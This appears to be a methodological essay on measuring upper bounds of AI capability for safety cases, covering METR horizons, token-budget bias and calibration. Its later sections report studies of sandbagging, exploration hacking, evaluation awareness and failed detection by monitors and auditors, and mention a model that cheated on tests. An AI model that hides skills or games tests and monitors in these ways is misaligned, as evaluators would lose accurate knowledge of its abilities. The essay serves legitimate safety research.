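METR tested an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in March 2026 and put its horizon at "at least 16 hours". The 95% confidence interval ran from 8.5 to 55 hours, according to The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*. Only 5 of the suite's 228 tasks would take a person 16 hours or more. The model had reached the suite's ceiling, the level above which the suite has too few hard tasks to tell strong models apart. METR calls measurements above 16 hours unstable and does not give precise estimates there.

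Five tasks cannot reliably separate even very different models. On a curve with the same slope as before, a model with a horizon of 20 hours would solve a 24-hour task 46% of the time, and one with a horizon of 100 hours would solve it 76% of the time. Out of five such tasks, the weaker model would solve 2.3 on average and the stronger one 3.8, but the stronger model would solve three or fewer about a third of the time. *How to game the METR plot* raises a similar objection about a range of task lengths that contained only 14 tasks, where one or two extra successes would lengthen the horizon significantly.

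Shorter tasks help a little. On one-hour tasks, the same curve gives the two models success rates of 92% and 98%. A benchmark with many tasks could detect that difference, but a few faulty tasks could hide it, as they may have on SWE-bench Verified. MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, has errors in about 6.5% of its questions. Understanding AI reports that GPT-4 scored 86.4% on it in 2023 and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2% in 2025, so two years of progress raised the score by less than four points.

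A reading of "at least 16 hours" is a lower bound on a model's horizon, but an inability claim needs an upper bound. The reading rules out only values below 16 hours. It could therefore refute a claim that the horizon is under 5 hours, but it can't support a claim that the horizon is under 40, because it doesn't rule out any value of 40 hours or more. A safety case starts from the assumption that the system is unsafe, so the 40-hour claim fails here even if the true horizon is 20 hours.

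The confidence interval does not support the claim, since its upper end is 55 hours. Even an upper end below 40 hours would not have established the claim, because near the top of the suite the interval depends heavily on the assumption that success falls off along a logistic curve, and five tasks are too few to check the curve's shape.

A ceiling on task difficulty can weaken a safety case even when the model's measured capability is low. The longest task that AISI has described in its cyber suite takes 12 hours, so a developer using that suite to defend a 40-hour limit has not tested the model near that limit.

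#### When every attempt fails

The developer could build some 40-hour tasks and test the claim directly. Suppose that it builds five and the model fails them all. If the model's true success rate on such tasks is p, the chance of n independent failures in a row is (1 − p)^n. The highest success rate still compatible with the result, at 95% confidence, is the one that brings this chance down to 5%:

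p_max = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Independent attempts, all failed | Success rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 50 | 6% |

Five failures are just enough to show that the 50% horizon is below 40 hours, because they put the upper limit on the success rate at 45%. Four failures would leave that limit at 53%, and one success in five attempts would raise it to about 66%.

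Even five clean failures would not show that a model can't do this kind of task. If its true success rate were 45%, an attacker who tried five times would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. The developer therefore has to decide which success rate would be dangerous before deciding how many tasks to build.

The attempts also have to be independent, but repeated runs of the same task are not independent. METR runs each task six times, so a model that failed every run on five tasks would have 30 failures, and using n = 30 would lower the limit to about 10%. But when METR tested GPT-5 on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, the model succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks and failed every time on another third. Most repeat runs would therefore add little information, and the right n is probably much closer to 5 than to 30.

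The formula covers only random error, so the model must also have made a full, uninterrupted attempt each time. If a token cap ended every attempt, or the model refused or deliberately underperformed, a hundred failures would be no better evidence of its ability than five.

The same limit applies to claims that a safeguard works. A monitor that catches every attack in a test has reached the test's ceiling, and its true miss rate could still be as high as p_max. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, traces the formula to Hanley and Lippman-Hand (1983) and calculates that ruling out a failure rate of 1% takes 298 clean trials. For rarer failures, a perfect record is weak evidence. Kaur compares failure rates of one in 1,000 and one in 2,000 and finds that 520 clean trials reduce the odds of the higher rate by only about a quarter.

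Long tasks are expensive to add to a benchmark because people have to do them first to establish how long they take. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that timing two specialists on each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take at least 3,200 hours and easily cost more than a million dollars. If a model then failed all 50, its success rate on tasks of that length could still be as high as 6%.

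## Measuring the size of the bias

A developer who knows that a token cap lowers its evaluation scores still has to find out by how much. Nobody can observe true capability directly, so the developer has to calibrate its routine evaluation against a better one. It tests a few models with both and uses the difference in scores to estimate the routine evaluation's bias.

Both instruments must be able to measure each model. A model that solves almost nothing on the routine instrument, or reaches the ceiling of the better one, gives no usable difference. The models should also span a range of capability, since the bias may change with capability. The developer then runs both instruments on the same tasks, subtracts the logarithm of one result from the logarithm of the other for each model, and fits the differences against capability and any condition that varied, such as the token budget.

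Between the two measurements, evaluators should change only the part of the evaluation they suspect of causing the bias. In January 2026, METR replaced its task suite and evaluation infrastructure together, and then had to work out which had changed its time-horizon estimates. It attributed most of the change to the new tasks and random noise, and a relatively small share to the infrastructure (METR, 2026).

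### Why the tasks should be the same

METR's Joel Becker gave a sense of how much the choice of tasks matters in an interview with Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*. Adding or removing a single task, he said, might have moved Claude Opus 4.6's horizon from about 14.5 hours to 8 or 20. If two instruments use different tasks, part of the difference between them comes from this kind of luck. If they use the same tasks, an unusually easy one raises both readings and largely cancels:

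variance of the difference = σ₁² + σ₂² − 2ρσ₁σ₂

Here σ₁ and σ₂ are the random errors in the logarithms of the two readings, and ρ is the correlation between those errors. Suppose each reading is uncertain by a factor of two either way, roughly as METR's was for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, and the better reading is seven times the routine one. If the errors are uncorrelated, the true ratio could be anywhere from 2.6 to 19. With a correlation of 0.9, the range narrows to 5.1–9.5.

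For token budgets, one set of runs can give the scores at both the small and the large budget. The evaluator runs every attempt at the large budget, records how many tokens the agent had used when it first succeeded, and counts the attempt as a failure at any budget below that number. McFadyen and colleagues built their curves this way, and *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) does the same for security agents with limits set in money. The agents in that study did not know their token or cost budgets. This matters because an agent that knows it has few tokens left might skip its checks and submit early, in which case cutting off a long run would understate what it can do on a small budget and make the bias look too large.

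### A calibration with three models

Suppose the developer from the 2-hour example has measured three models, each at a tight budget and a large one. The last pair of figures follows AISI's estimates for the strongest models, and the rest are invented.

| Model | Tight budget (hours) | Large budget (hours) | Ratio | Bias (natural logarithm) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 2 | 4 | −1.39 |
| B | 1 | 5 | 5 | −1.61 |
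| C | 2 | 14 | 7 | −1.95 |

The three ratios rise with capability, whereas a constant bias would make them equal. One would expect this rise if the cap mainly cuts off long tasks.

A fourth model now reads 4 hours at the tight budget, and the developer wants to predict its large-budget reading. Multiplying by 7, the largest ratio so far, gives 28 hours. That assumes the ratio stops growing at model C. A least-squares line through the logarithms lets it continue to grow:

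ln(large) = 1.65 + 1.40 · ln(tight)

For a tight reading of 4 hours, the line gives a large reading of about 36 hours, nine times as long. Each doubling of the tight reading multiplies the large one by about 2.6. Fitting a line to the hours themselves would work less well. It would give 30 hours for the fourth model, but a negative horizon for any model with a tight reading of 15 minutes.

The line misses model B by only 4%, but three models are too few to choose between it and a slightly bent curve that passes through all three points. The curve gives 44 hours for the fourth model, which is above the developer's limit of 40 hours, while the line gives a value below the limit.

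The result also depends heavily on model C. AISI's 14-hour estimate for that model is probably longer than any task in its suite. If the true large-budget figure were 10 hours, the line's prediction for the fourth model would drop from 36 hours to 23. Measuring one more model near the 4-hour reading at both budgets would help far more than a more sophisticated fitting method. A developer who also wants to estimate the effect of different agent software needs another coefficient, and so needs more models.

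### Larger budgets and the plateau test

The calibration treats the large-budget reading as correct, though that reading is too low as well if the score was still rising when the evaluation stopped. To decide whether it was, McFadyen and colleagues compare the score at the full budget B with the score at half of it:

g = (score at B − score at B/2) / log₁₀ 2

The rate of improvement is the gain in percentage points per tenfold increase in tokens, and a rate under 1 counts as a plateau. The rate can be high even if the total gain is small. Scores on TerminalBench rose only 1.3 points beyond the usual budget, but the budget grew only from 7.3 to 10 million tokens, so the rate was about 9 points per tenfold increase. By this rule, all six models were still improving when the runs ended.

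Whether a model counts as having plateaued can depend on one or two runs. With 100 pass-or-fail tasks and five runs of each, the model still counts as having plateaued if one run first succeeds in the second half of the budget, but not if two do. With FrontierMath's 12 tasks, one such late success is enough to rule out a plateau. An evaluator who claims a plateau should therefore report the number of late successes.

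AISI is trying to define a "minimum informative budget" by checking whether a model's reach, meaning the range of tasks it can solve at all, has stopped growing with more tokens. McFadyen and colleagues count a task only after at least two successful runs, to exclude lucky successes. The average score can keep rising after reach has levelled off, because the model solves the same tasks more reliably. It can also barely change when the model solves one very long task for the first time. For a claim about 40-hour attacks, that one task matters more than the average. Evaluators have to find the budget again for each new generation of models, since MIRI found that the largest useful budget grows over time.

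When many attempts run out of tokens, evaluators have a reason to try a larger budget, but the number of such attempts doesn't measure the size of the bias. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) reports on two models that attempted Cybench, a set of hacking exercises. Model F hit its limit of 2.5 million tokens in 19% of its failures. Model E hit the limit regularly, but its success rate barely improved at much larger budgets, apparently because it spent the extra tokens unproductively.

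#### What the larger budget costs

Running three models five times on each of 71 hacking tasks would cost about $11,000, at AISI's average of about $10 for a run of up to 50 million tokens. AISI found that each doubling of the budget adds about the same number of points to the success rate, so each further gain of the same size costs about twice as much as the last. AISI's *Optimal stopping* introduces a tool that could save some of this money by ending an evaluation once its estimates are precise or stable.

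Irregular suggests choosing the budget with the lowest cost per success, which is the cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. This is sensible for routine testing, but the success rate may not have levelled off at that budget. With a larger budget, the model may solve more tasks at a higher cost for each, and an attacker who wants one particular target may be willing to pay that.

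#### What a plateau leaves open

A plateau shows only that a larger token budget, used in the same way, no longer raises the score. On HealthBench, all six models levelled off within 16,000 tokens, but letting them submit more answers raised the success rate by 14 points, and splitting the budget into ten separate attempts raised it from 50% to 78%. Both gains are measured on the model's best answer, which a patient might not be able to pick out, but they show that the models could produce better answers than the plateau suggested.

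How an agent divides its tokens among sessions matters on long tasks too. In *When Agents Slow Down* (2026), coding agents had 100 million tokens for a shape-packing puzzle. Splitting the tokens across three sessions beat one long session by 264 Elo points and ten short sessions by 355. On the usual Elo scale, a lead of 264 points means winning about 82% of comparisons. An evaluator who saw the single long session level off could easily have mistaken that for the agent's limit.

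Two models can also level off for opposite reasons. In AISI's simulated attack on a company network, Claude Sonnet 4.5 stopped improving apparently because the later steps were too hard for it, while Claude Mythos Preview levelled off after completing most of the steps. Bias from causes other than the token cap needs other measurements.

### Stronger elicitation than users can manage

An evaluator can also try to elicit more capability from a model than any expected user could. If the model still scores below the threshold, users with weaker elicitation are unlikely to bring it above. The difference between this score and the routine evaluation's score may overstate the bias, but overstating it makes an inability argument more cautious.

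An evaluation can give the model information that users would not have. When McFadyen and colleagues told models whether each answer was correct, repeated submissions raised the success rate on Humanity's Last Exam by 25 points, compared with 9 points when the models had to judge for themselves. Evaluators may also get special access. For its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) received the model's raw reasoning, a guide to setting up OpenAI's Codex software and a "railfree" version of the model, whose name suggests it had fewer safeguards.

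The evaluator has to know what users can do, and that can change within days, as it did when Claude Code outperformed the CORE-Bench team's software. The comparison with users is also not useful if the danger is a model acting on its own.

Trying many set-ups is expensive. According to Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck*, one run of GAIA, a benchmark for general-purpose assistants, can cost $2,829 with a frontier model. At that price, testing ten set-ups for each of three models would cost about $85,000. Picking the best of ten also inflates the measured score, because the best set-up's result is partly due to luck on those tasks. The evaluator can avoid this by using half of the tasks to choose the set-up and the other half to measure the model.

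### Reading transcripts and failed tasks

Reviewers can read failed runs to separate real failures from spurious ones, such as refusals and scoring errors. In AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*, reviewers first read a sample of failures on ten tasks. They then looked for the same faults more widely, using message counts, keyword searches and a language model that labelled messages.

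AISI found that one model had refused to engage in about 30% of its attempts. Many of its transcripts contained around 800 messages, nearly all variants of the same apology, and it had used the answer submission tool 60,000 times in 710 attempts. AISI concluded that it could not comment on whether the model could solve the tasks it had not tried. The review showed how many runs were spoiled, but not what the model would have scored without the fault. To measure that, an evaluator has to remove the cause and rerun the affected tasks.

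If the fault is in the test rather than the model's behaviour, rescoring may be enough. According to *tdko's shortform*, a forum thread, GPT-5's measured horizon of 137 minutes would have been as high as 161 minutes without spurious failures. That is a factor of about 1.2, much smaller than the factor of 7 for the token cap.

Many of AISI's 6,390 transcripts were longer than 10,000 words, so people can read only a sample. If the sample is random, reviewers can put an upper limit on the share of problems they missed. For example, if they read 50 randomly chosen failures and find nothing wrong, up to 6% of all failures could still be spurious, by the same formula as for a model that fails 50 tasks in a row. AISI's reviewers had no sampling plan that would support such a limit, which the case study lists as a weakness.

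Reviewers should also read successful runs. If they look only at failures, they will find only errors that lowered the score, and their corrected figure will tend to be too high. GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated, so the errors that raised its score could have been much larger than those that lowered it.

### A second instrument

More tokens, better agent software and closer reading all improve the existing test, but a different test can reveal faults in the tasks. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes METR's expenditure horizon, the budget at which an AI agent and a human would achieve the same improvement. METR tried it on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public competition to train a small language model as fast as possible. Each agent could spend up to $10,000 per run, and METR scored how much faster training became instead of setting a pass mark.

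The six models had expenditure horizons between $0 and $3,300. The early apparent gains from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 were random noise. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made real improvements of about 1% and 1.5%. METR (2026) later used a cheaper version of the speedrun as one of five tasks in its preliminary evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5, alongside a test of conceptual argument.

These results do not translate directly into hours, so a 1.5% faster training run cannot show that a 2-hour horizon should have been 14 hours. A developer can compare how the two instruments rank models and, with enough models measured on both, could fit a relation between them. But the new instrument has its own errors. METR's figure for human costs, about $2,500 for each 1% of speed, is based on interviews with two contributors and estimates by an AI model, and METR calls it very uncertain.

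Adding longer tasks to the old instrument lets results still be reported in hours, but it is expensive. Lee also doubts that many experienced programmers would agree to spend 160 hours on a single task.

#### When two instruments share a fault

Suppose that the second instrument does report in hours and also gives 2. It is tempting to conclude that the first reading was right. But subtracting one reading from the other removes the true capability:

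reading₁ − reading₂ = bias₁ − bias₂ + random error

Two matching readings suggest that the biases are about equal, but both biases could be zero, or both instruments could read low by a factor of seven. The same problem affects the three-model calibration. If weak agent software lowers model C's readings by a factor of 1.5 at both budgets, the ratio between them is still 7, but the true horizon is 21 hours instead of 14.

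Shared faults are easy to introduce without noticing. McFadyen and colleagues used the same small language model, GPT-4o-mini, to grade both Humanity's Last Exam and HealthBench. They checked that unreliable grading did not explain the large gains on those two benchmarks from splitting the budget. Without that check, seeing the same pattern on both would have been weak evidence, because the shared grader could have caused it.

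In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin objects that METR's tasks are unrealistic, partly because a program must be able to score them and because they rarely punish mistakes. AISI's hacking exercises are also scored automatically, so similar trends on the two suites don't answer his objection. Tasks scored by people are a better check. In METR's November suite, METR's staff judged new AI evaluations designed by models and, according to Newsroom America, considered none of them useful. This result doesn't measure the bias of the automatically scored tasks, because the skill being tested differs as well as the scoring, but it reveals a weakness that another set of automatically scored tasks could have missed.

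Before comparing two instruments, a developer should list the suspected causes of bias and check which affect both. Some causes lie in the model, so a new set of tasks will not remove them. For example, a model that refuses hacking requests may refuse them in any set of tasks. A model that deliberately underperforms whenever it recognises a test may lower all its scores by a similar factor, in which case comparing them would not reveal the bias.

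## Checking that the calibration applies to the model being judged

A developer who uses the calibration to correct a new model's evaluation result assumes that the model's bias follows the same pattern as in earlier models. The developer can validate this assumption by using the calibration to predict results that were not used to build it.

### Predicting the newest generation

The developer can try this check on models it already has by fitting the calibration to the older models, predicting the newest one's large-budget reading, and comparing the prediction with the measurement. In the three-model example, a line fitted to models A and B alone multiplies the large-budget reading by 2.5 for each doubling of the tight-budget reading. Model C's tight-budget reading is 2 hours, so the line predicts a large-budget reading of 12.5 hours. The measured reading is 14 hours, 12% above the prediction.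 Reusing model B's ratio of 5 would have given a prediction of 10 hours, and the measured reading is 40% above that.

A 12% error can decide the case when the prediction is near the limit. The line through all three models predicted about 36 hours for a fourth model measured at 4 hours. If the true figure were again 12% above the prediction, it would be nearly 41 hours, and the claim that the model stays below 40 hours would be false.

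The difficulty of the test depends on which model the developer leaves out. A calibration fitted to models A and C predicts 5.3 hours for model B, 6% above the measured 5 hours. That is an easier test, because B lies between the other two. New models are usually stronger than all earlier ones, so the developer needs to know how well the calibration works for models stronger than those it was fitted to. It should also write down the prediction before it starts the large-budget runs. Otherwise it can choose between a straight line and a curve after seeing which one fits.

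A calibration can be tested again on each new generation of models, but there are few generations. A calibration that has predicted three generations correctly could still be wrong for up to 63% of future generations, at 95% confidence, by the formula used for a model that fails every attempt. A change in how developers train models can also end a pattern that has held for years. Token caps barely lowered the scores of models released before November 2025, so a calibration fitted to those models would have passed every test until then and failed on the next generation.

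#### Task types and lengths

The developer should repeat the exercise for each type of task, because a calibration from one type may not hold for another. A correction fitted to FrontierMath, for example, would be badly wrong for HealthBench, where McFadyen and colleagues found almost no gain from larger token budgets. To find out whether a calibration from software tasks also works for hacking, the developer has to predict some hacking results and then measure them.

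The calibration needs a separate check at each task length because errors at different lengths can cancel in an average. Suppose the calibration predicts a 90% success rate on short tasks and 20% on long ones, and the developer then measures 80% and 30%. With equal numbers of each, the predicted and measured averages are both 55%. But the calibration understates the model's ability on long tasks, which are the ones that matter for a claim about 40-hour attacks.

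This work should produce a written record of the range in which predictions held. In the example, the record would cover tight-budget readings from half an hour to 2 hours, one kind of agent software, and tasks of up to 12 hours, as in AISI's suite. A new model with a 2-hour reading would be within the range of readings, but one with a 4-hour reading would not. For both models, the 40-hour limit is far outside the range of task lengths. Anything outside the record is uncalibrated, so the developer has to use a worst-case assumption.

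### A model that recognises the test

A calibration can pass all these checks and still be wrong if the new model does something that no earlier model did. The hardest example is deliberate underperformance, also called sandbagging, in which a model does worse on a test than it can because it is a test. In logarithms, the bias then has two parts:

bias = b(capability, conditions) + s · u

Here b is the bias that the developer has calibrated, such as the effect of a token cap. The second part, u, is the effect of holding back, which is negative. The switch s is 1 if the model recognises the test and holds back, and 0 otherwise. If s was 0 for every earlier model, their readings contain no information about u, however many models the developer measured.

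Suppose the new model's true horizon is 60 hours, but it performs like model C whenever it recognises a test. Its measured horizon is then 2 hours at the tight budget and 14 at the large one. The calibration predicts about 14, so the validation looks like a complete success, although the true horizon is more than four times as long and well over the limit.

METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says that AI systems are typically aware when they are being tested, and warns that capable models may moderate their performance. This awareness also seems to grow as a by-product of ordinary training. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) cites work in which models mentioned being tested much more often after reinforcement learning (training that rewards successful attempts) aimed only at improving their capabilities. Older models may therefore be a poor guide to how a newer one responds to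 the same test.

However, a model can recognise a test without acting on it, and most of the evidence is about models that behave more safely when tested, which doesn't show that they hide skills. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* also cites a benchmark on which models reacted more to safety tests than to capability tests. This is only partly reassuring for a safety case, because a model may take a hacking exercise for a safety test even though it measures a capability.

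*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) suggests that measuring each model's awareness and adding it to the calibration as a variable would not work. It compared six ways of measuring awareness in open models and found that the results were barely correlated. A model could score low on the chosen measure and still react strongly to the test.

The type of task may also matter. In *In-Context Environments Induce Evaluation-Awareness in Language Models* (2026), models that stated an intention to underperform on programming tasks still produced correct code. The paper suggests that tests with structured, checkable outputs may be more reliable than multiple-choice questions. But models trained to underperform did so on code too, so programming tasks offer only limited protection.

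### Experiments with known hidden skills

Nobody can tell how often a detection method misses hidden skills in ordinary models, so researchers train a model to hide a skill they know it has. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, built models that performed well only when the prompt contained a password and otherwise imitated a much weaker model. The score with the password shows the true capability, so the experimenters can measure how much of that capability evaluators recover without the password.

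*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a blind contest between two teams in which AISI used such models. A red team prepared five models. Two underperformed by 10 percentage points or more on at least one of the tests. The other three were honest, though the red team had given two of them odd habits, such as switching languages mid-reasoning, to raise false alarms. A blue team of three or four people had to work out which models were sandbagging and on which tests. It had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and examine the models' internal activity, then another 80 in which it could also train the models.

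| Methods allowed | Sandbagging models caught | Honest models wrongly flagged | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcripts, prompts, internal activity | 1 of 2 | 3 of 3 | 1 of 5 |
| The same, plus training | 1 of 2 | 2 of 3 | 2 of 5 |

The blue team did worse than chance in both phases. After the first phase, it recommended deploying only one of the five models, Cedar, which was sandbagging on all five tests. Cedar imitated a real weaker model so closely that the team found nothing suspicious in its transcripts. In the second phase, training revealed Cedar's sandbagging, but the team then lost confidence in its correct verdict on Oak, the other sandbagging model.

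In one false alarm, the blue team was 95% confident that the honest model Yew was sandbagging. Yew was a copy of a small model that the team already knew and trusted, padded with extra layers that did nothing. The team expected a model of Yew's apparent size to be stronger. A safety reviewer who expects a new model to follow the trend of its predecessors could make the same mistake.

These results don't give usable detection rates. Catching one of two models is consistent with a true rate between about 1% and 99%, and Taylor and colleagues warn that they had one blue team and too few models for statistical guarantees. The rules may also have pushed the team towards extreme verdicts, since to win, it had to be at least 90% confident that a sandbagging model was sandbagging. The contest does show that a model can hide a skill from people who spend weeks of combined effort looking for it.

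#### Signals in the answers and inside the model

A test from clinical psychology, explained in *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026), looks for deliberate underperformance using only a person's answers. Somebody who doesn't know the answers to multiple-choice questions will score about as well as a guesser, so a much lower score implies that the person knows the right answers and avoids them. A guesser facing 100 questions with four options each would get 17 or fewer right less than 5% of the time.

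The test failed in a pilot on small models that researchers had told to underperform. According to *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026), one of them, Llama-3-8B, chose its answers largely by their position in the list. Answering that way gives a score close to chance, which is also what a model that didn't know the answers would get. A score at chance therefore doesn't rule out sandbagging, though a score far below chance would still be strong evidence of it.

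Looking inside the model worked somewhat better in AISI's contest. The blue team trained probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, to distinguish honest from dishonest statements. The probes correctly pointed to Cedar on many tests. But they also reacted to double negatives, one of the habits the red team had added, and the blue team didn't trust the probes enough to act on their results.

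Another option is to add random noise to a model's parameters, because noise may disrupt sandbagging before it destroys the hidden skill. After the contest, the researchers found that the best noisy version scored about 9% higher than the original on tests where a model was sandbagging, and about 4% higher where it was not. That difference is too small to separate the two cases reliably.

Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026), in *Exploration Hacking*, had more success detecting sandbagging in models they had trained to underperform on programming and biology tasks. A monitoring model distinguished these from weak but honest models, even when given only their final answers. The researchers call this encouraging but expected, since their models reasoned openly about underperforming. Detection seems to depend heavily on the kind of sandbagging, so a rate measured on one kind can't be assumed to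 hold for a model whose behaviour is unknown.

### When further training gives an upper bound

A developer that can remove sandbagging may not need to detect it. For each test, Taylor and colleagues trained each sandbagging model to imitate one correct solution from a stronger model. This single example was enough to restore both models' full performance on the tests where they had held back. Oak had underperformed only on the hacking exercises, and the blue team ran out of time to train it on those, so the researchers confirmed its recovery only after the contest.

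The gain from training is a poor estimate of the bias. Training raised Oak's score on the hacking exercises by about 35 points, but the password raised it by only 13, so most of the gain was ordinary improvement. Some honest models also gained 10 points on other tests. For an inability claim, this error is cautious because it overstates the model's capability. If attackers could train the model themselves, the whole 35 points would count as capability under the claim.

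Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* gives the conditions under which a score after training can serve as an upper bound. The developer trains the model on one set of tasks and tests it on another. If the model would underperform on the test tasks, it must also underperform on the training tasks, or training has nothing to correct. The training signal must then penalize the underperformance, and the penalty must remove it. A developer who can't show all this has to argue separately that the model is unlikely to sandbag.

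#### Underperformance that training never meets

A model might hold back only on the few tasks that matter most. Redwood describes a hypothetical developer that has ten dangerous tasks, trains the model on five and tests it on the other five. If the model underperforms only on a task in the test set, the training doesn't address the underperformance. Oak behaved this way. Training it on general reasoning questions raised its score on them by 7 points but left its hacking score unchanged. Cedar underperformed broadly, and training it on almost any test improved its scores on the others.

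The developer could train on tasks very close to the test tasks, but this may teach the model a skill that it lacked. If somebody else wrote the training examples, the model may also notice that the text isn't its own. It could then imitate the examples well and still underperform when it writes its own answers. Redwood suggests mixing passages from people and from the model so that the model can't tell which is coming next.

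*Removing Sandbagging in LLMs by Training with Weak Supervision* shows how much this condition matters. The researchers had only weaker models to supervise their sandbagging models, which they trained first on the weaker models' answers and then with reinforcement learning. According to The Decoder's *Researchers may have found a way to stop AI models*, this recovered between 88% and 99% of full performance. When the model could tell training from deployment and had a very weak supervisor, the share recovered fell from 88% to 36% in mathematics and from 99% to 60% in science. A model that can tell the two apart performs well during training, which leaves nothing to correct, and holds back again once deployed.

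#### A signal that doesn't punish it

Training can't correct underperformance that the trainer fails to notice. People who judge the answers must be able to tell the model's best work from something slightly worse, and people who write demonstrations must be able to do the task at least as well as the model. In 2024, Greenblatt and colleagues found that one good demonstration was often enough to recover most of a hidden skill on tasks with long answers, and a few hundred were enough on multiple-choice questions. When the demonstrations were often wrong, performance stayed lower no matter how many they used.

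People may also demonstrate a method that doesn't suit the model. Redwood notes that agents on METR's RE-Bench tasks call the scoring program about eight times as often as people do. A model that learned to work at a human pace might perform below its ability. For a claim about 40-hour attacks, experts would have to spend a week on each demonstration, which might still not show the model's best strategy.

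#### Punishment that doesn't remove it

Reinforcement learning needs no demonstrations, but it can reward only what the model tries. Suppose a model makes a good attempt once in 1,000 tries and the trainer samples 16 attempts per task. The chance that at least one is good is 1 − 0.999^16, or about 1.6%. In a common form of this training, the trainer compares each attempt with the average of its group, so the model learns nothing from a group of equally bad attempts. A model could keep its skill hidden throughout training by avoiding good attempts on purpose, which researchers call exploration hacking.

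Jang and colleagues took a model that passed about 65% of a set of programming tests and trained it to hold back whenever it saw signs of a safety evaluation. It then passed about 20% in that setting. Reinforcement learning did not restore the hidden performance in the most strongly trained version, which kept its normal score elsewhere. About 100 steps of training on correct examples did restore it. The researchers took these examples from a smaller model and kept only those that scored well. Failure to improve during reinforcement learning is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks a skill, and a developer should try training on examples first.

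When Redwood published its conditions, the author did not believe models were capable of such targeted sandbagging. Jang and colleagues have since found that leading models can reason explicitly about holding back during training if they know enough about that training. The models did so more often when they found the information in their surroundings than when the prompt supplied it. The researchers concluded that the models could plan such behaviour but had little tendency to act on it. This supports a claim that sandbagging is unlikely in today's models, though a change in training could alter the tendency without changing the ability.

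All these experiments share a weakness that Redwood identified, which is that researchers deliberately trained the models to underperform. A model that came to underperform on its own might resist training more strongly, and Taylor and colleagues warn that password-locked models may be unusually easy to restore. The experiments also cover only skills that researchers can already observe. Redwood recommends testing several different kinds of underperformance. If training removes all of them, there is a stronger argument that it will also remove an unknown kind, though that argument still rests on analogy.

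### Screening transcripts

Evaluators also search test transcripts for signs that a model knew it was being tested or deliberately underperformed. METR runs automated monitors over its evaluations to catch cheating and deliberate underperformance. In a related experiment, METR gave agents a second task to carry out alongside the stated one and had another model monitor them for signs of the second task. The monitor's success rate depended on the relative strength of the two models, so evaluators need to retest a monitor that worked on last year's agents before using it on this year's.

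The Decoder reports that Anthropic's model card for Claude Opus 4.6 already showed models getting better at recognising tests and adjusting their behaviour. When a model says in its reasoning that it is being tested, evaluators can remove that remark, or insert one, and see whether the behaviour changes. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites one study in which such edits changed how often models acted covertly, and another in which they had at most small effects on the answers of open reasoning models.

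The main objection to screening is that a model need not state what it knows or intends. The same paper cites evidence that models which had learned about evaluations in training may behave more safely in tests without ever mentioning them. It also describes work with a model whose habit of adding optional labels to its code is a marker of awareness, which researchers can use to find cases where the model shows awareness of a test without mentioning it. A model can also hide a skill without saying so, as Cedar did when it underperformed and left no sign of this in its reasoning or answers.

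How much a clean transcript is worth depends on two rates, which evaluators can estimate only with models whose hidden skills they know:

odds of sandbagging after a clean screen = odds before × (1 − d) / (1 − f)

Here d is the share of sandbagging models that the screen flags, and f is the share of honest models that it flags. If d is 80% and f is 10%, a clean result lowers the estimated probability that a model is sandbagging from 10% to about 2.4%. If the screen flags both kinds equally often, a clean result leaves that probability unchanged.

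The value of d may be high for a model that has to reason aloud to underperform. Taylor and colleagues think that current models probably couldn't reliably escape detection without special training, though they give no firm assurance of this. For a model like Cedar, d could be close to zero. A developer who relies on screening therefore also needs evidence that the model can't underperform without reasoning about it in the transcript.

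## Corrections and safety margins

Once a calibration has correctly predicted results outside its own data, the developer can use it to correct the new model's 2-hour reading. Multiplying by 7 gives 14 hours. The reading and the factor of 7 are both uncertain, so the developer also has to decide how far below the 40-hour limit the corrected value must be.

### Correcting the reading

Under JCGM's *Evaluation of measurement data* (2008), a general guide to expressing uncertainty in measurement, a laboratory first corrects a result for every significant bias it recognises, then estimates the uncertainty of the corrected result, including the uncertainty of the correction itself. One example in the guide is a voltmeter that disturbs the circuit it measures. The laboratory can calculate the effect from the electrical properties of the meter and the circuit, but it knows those only approximately,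 so the correction is approximate too.

According to JCGM's vocabulary, a correction can be a number to add, a factor or an entry in a table. Correcting for the token cap means multiplying by 7, which is the same as adding 1.95 to the natural logarithm. If the factor of 7 could itself be wrong by a factor of 1.5, the correction has an uncertainty of 0.41 on the log scale, and only that uncertainty belongs in the error bars.

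JCGM advises against widening the error bars instead of correcting for a known bias, except in very special circumstances. If a developer left the reading at 2 hours and widened the error bars to a factor of 7 either way, the interval would run from 17 minutes to 14 hours. Its lower half would cover values that the developer has good reason to reject, and its upper end would be the developer's best estimate.

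Laboratories may skip a correction that is small compared with the overall uncertainty. Skipping corrections is riskier in a safety case if they all point the same way. The spurious failures in METR's test of GPT-5 lowered its measured horizon by a factor of about 1.2, which seems negligible when the uncertainty is a factor of 2. Four such biases would together lower the measured horizon by a factor of about 2.

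A developer can estimate the uncertainty statistically or by judgement. For example, it can estimate the random error of its test suite by resampling the tasks, but it may have to judge how far off a correction measured on other models could be for this one. JCGM expresses both kinds of uncertainty as standard deviations and combines them in the same way. Neither kind includes a bias that nobody has recognised, such as deliberate underperformance that no earlier model showed.

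### The 40-hour claim in numbers

Suppose the reading has a standard uncertainty of a factor of 1.8 and the correction one of a factor of 1.5. If the two errors are independent, their variances add:

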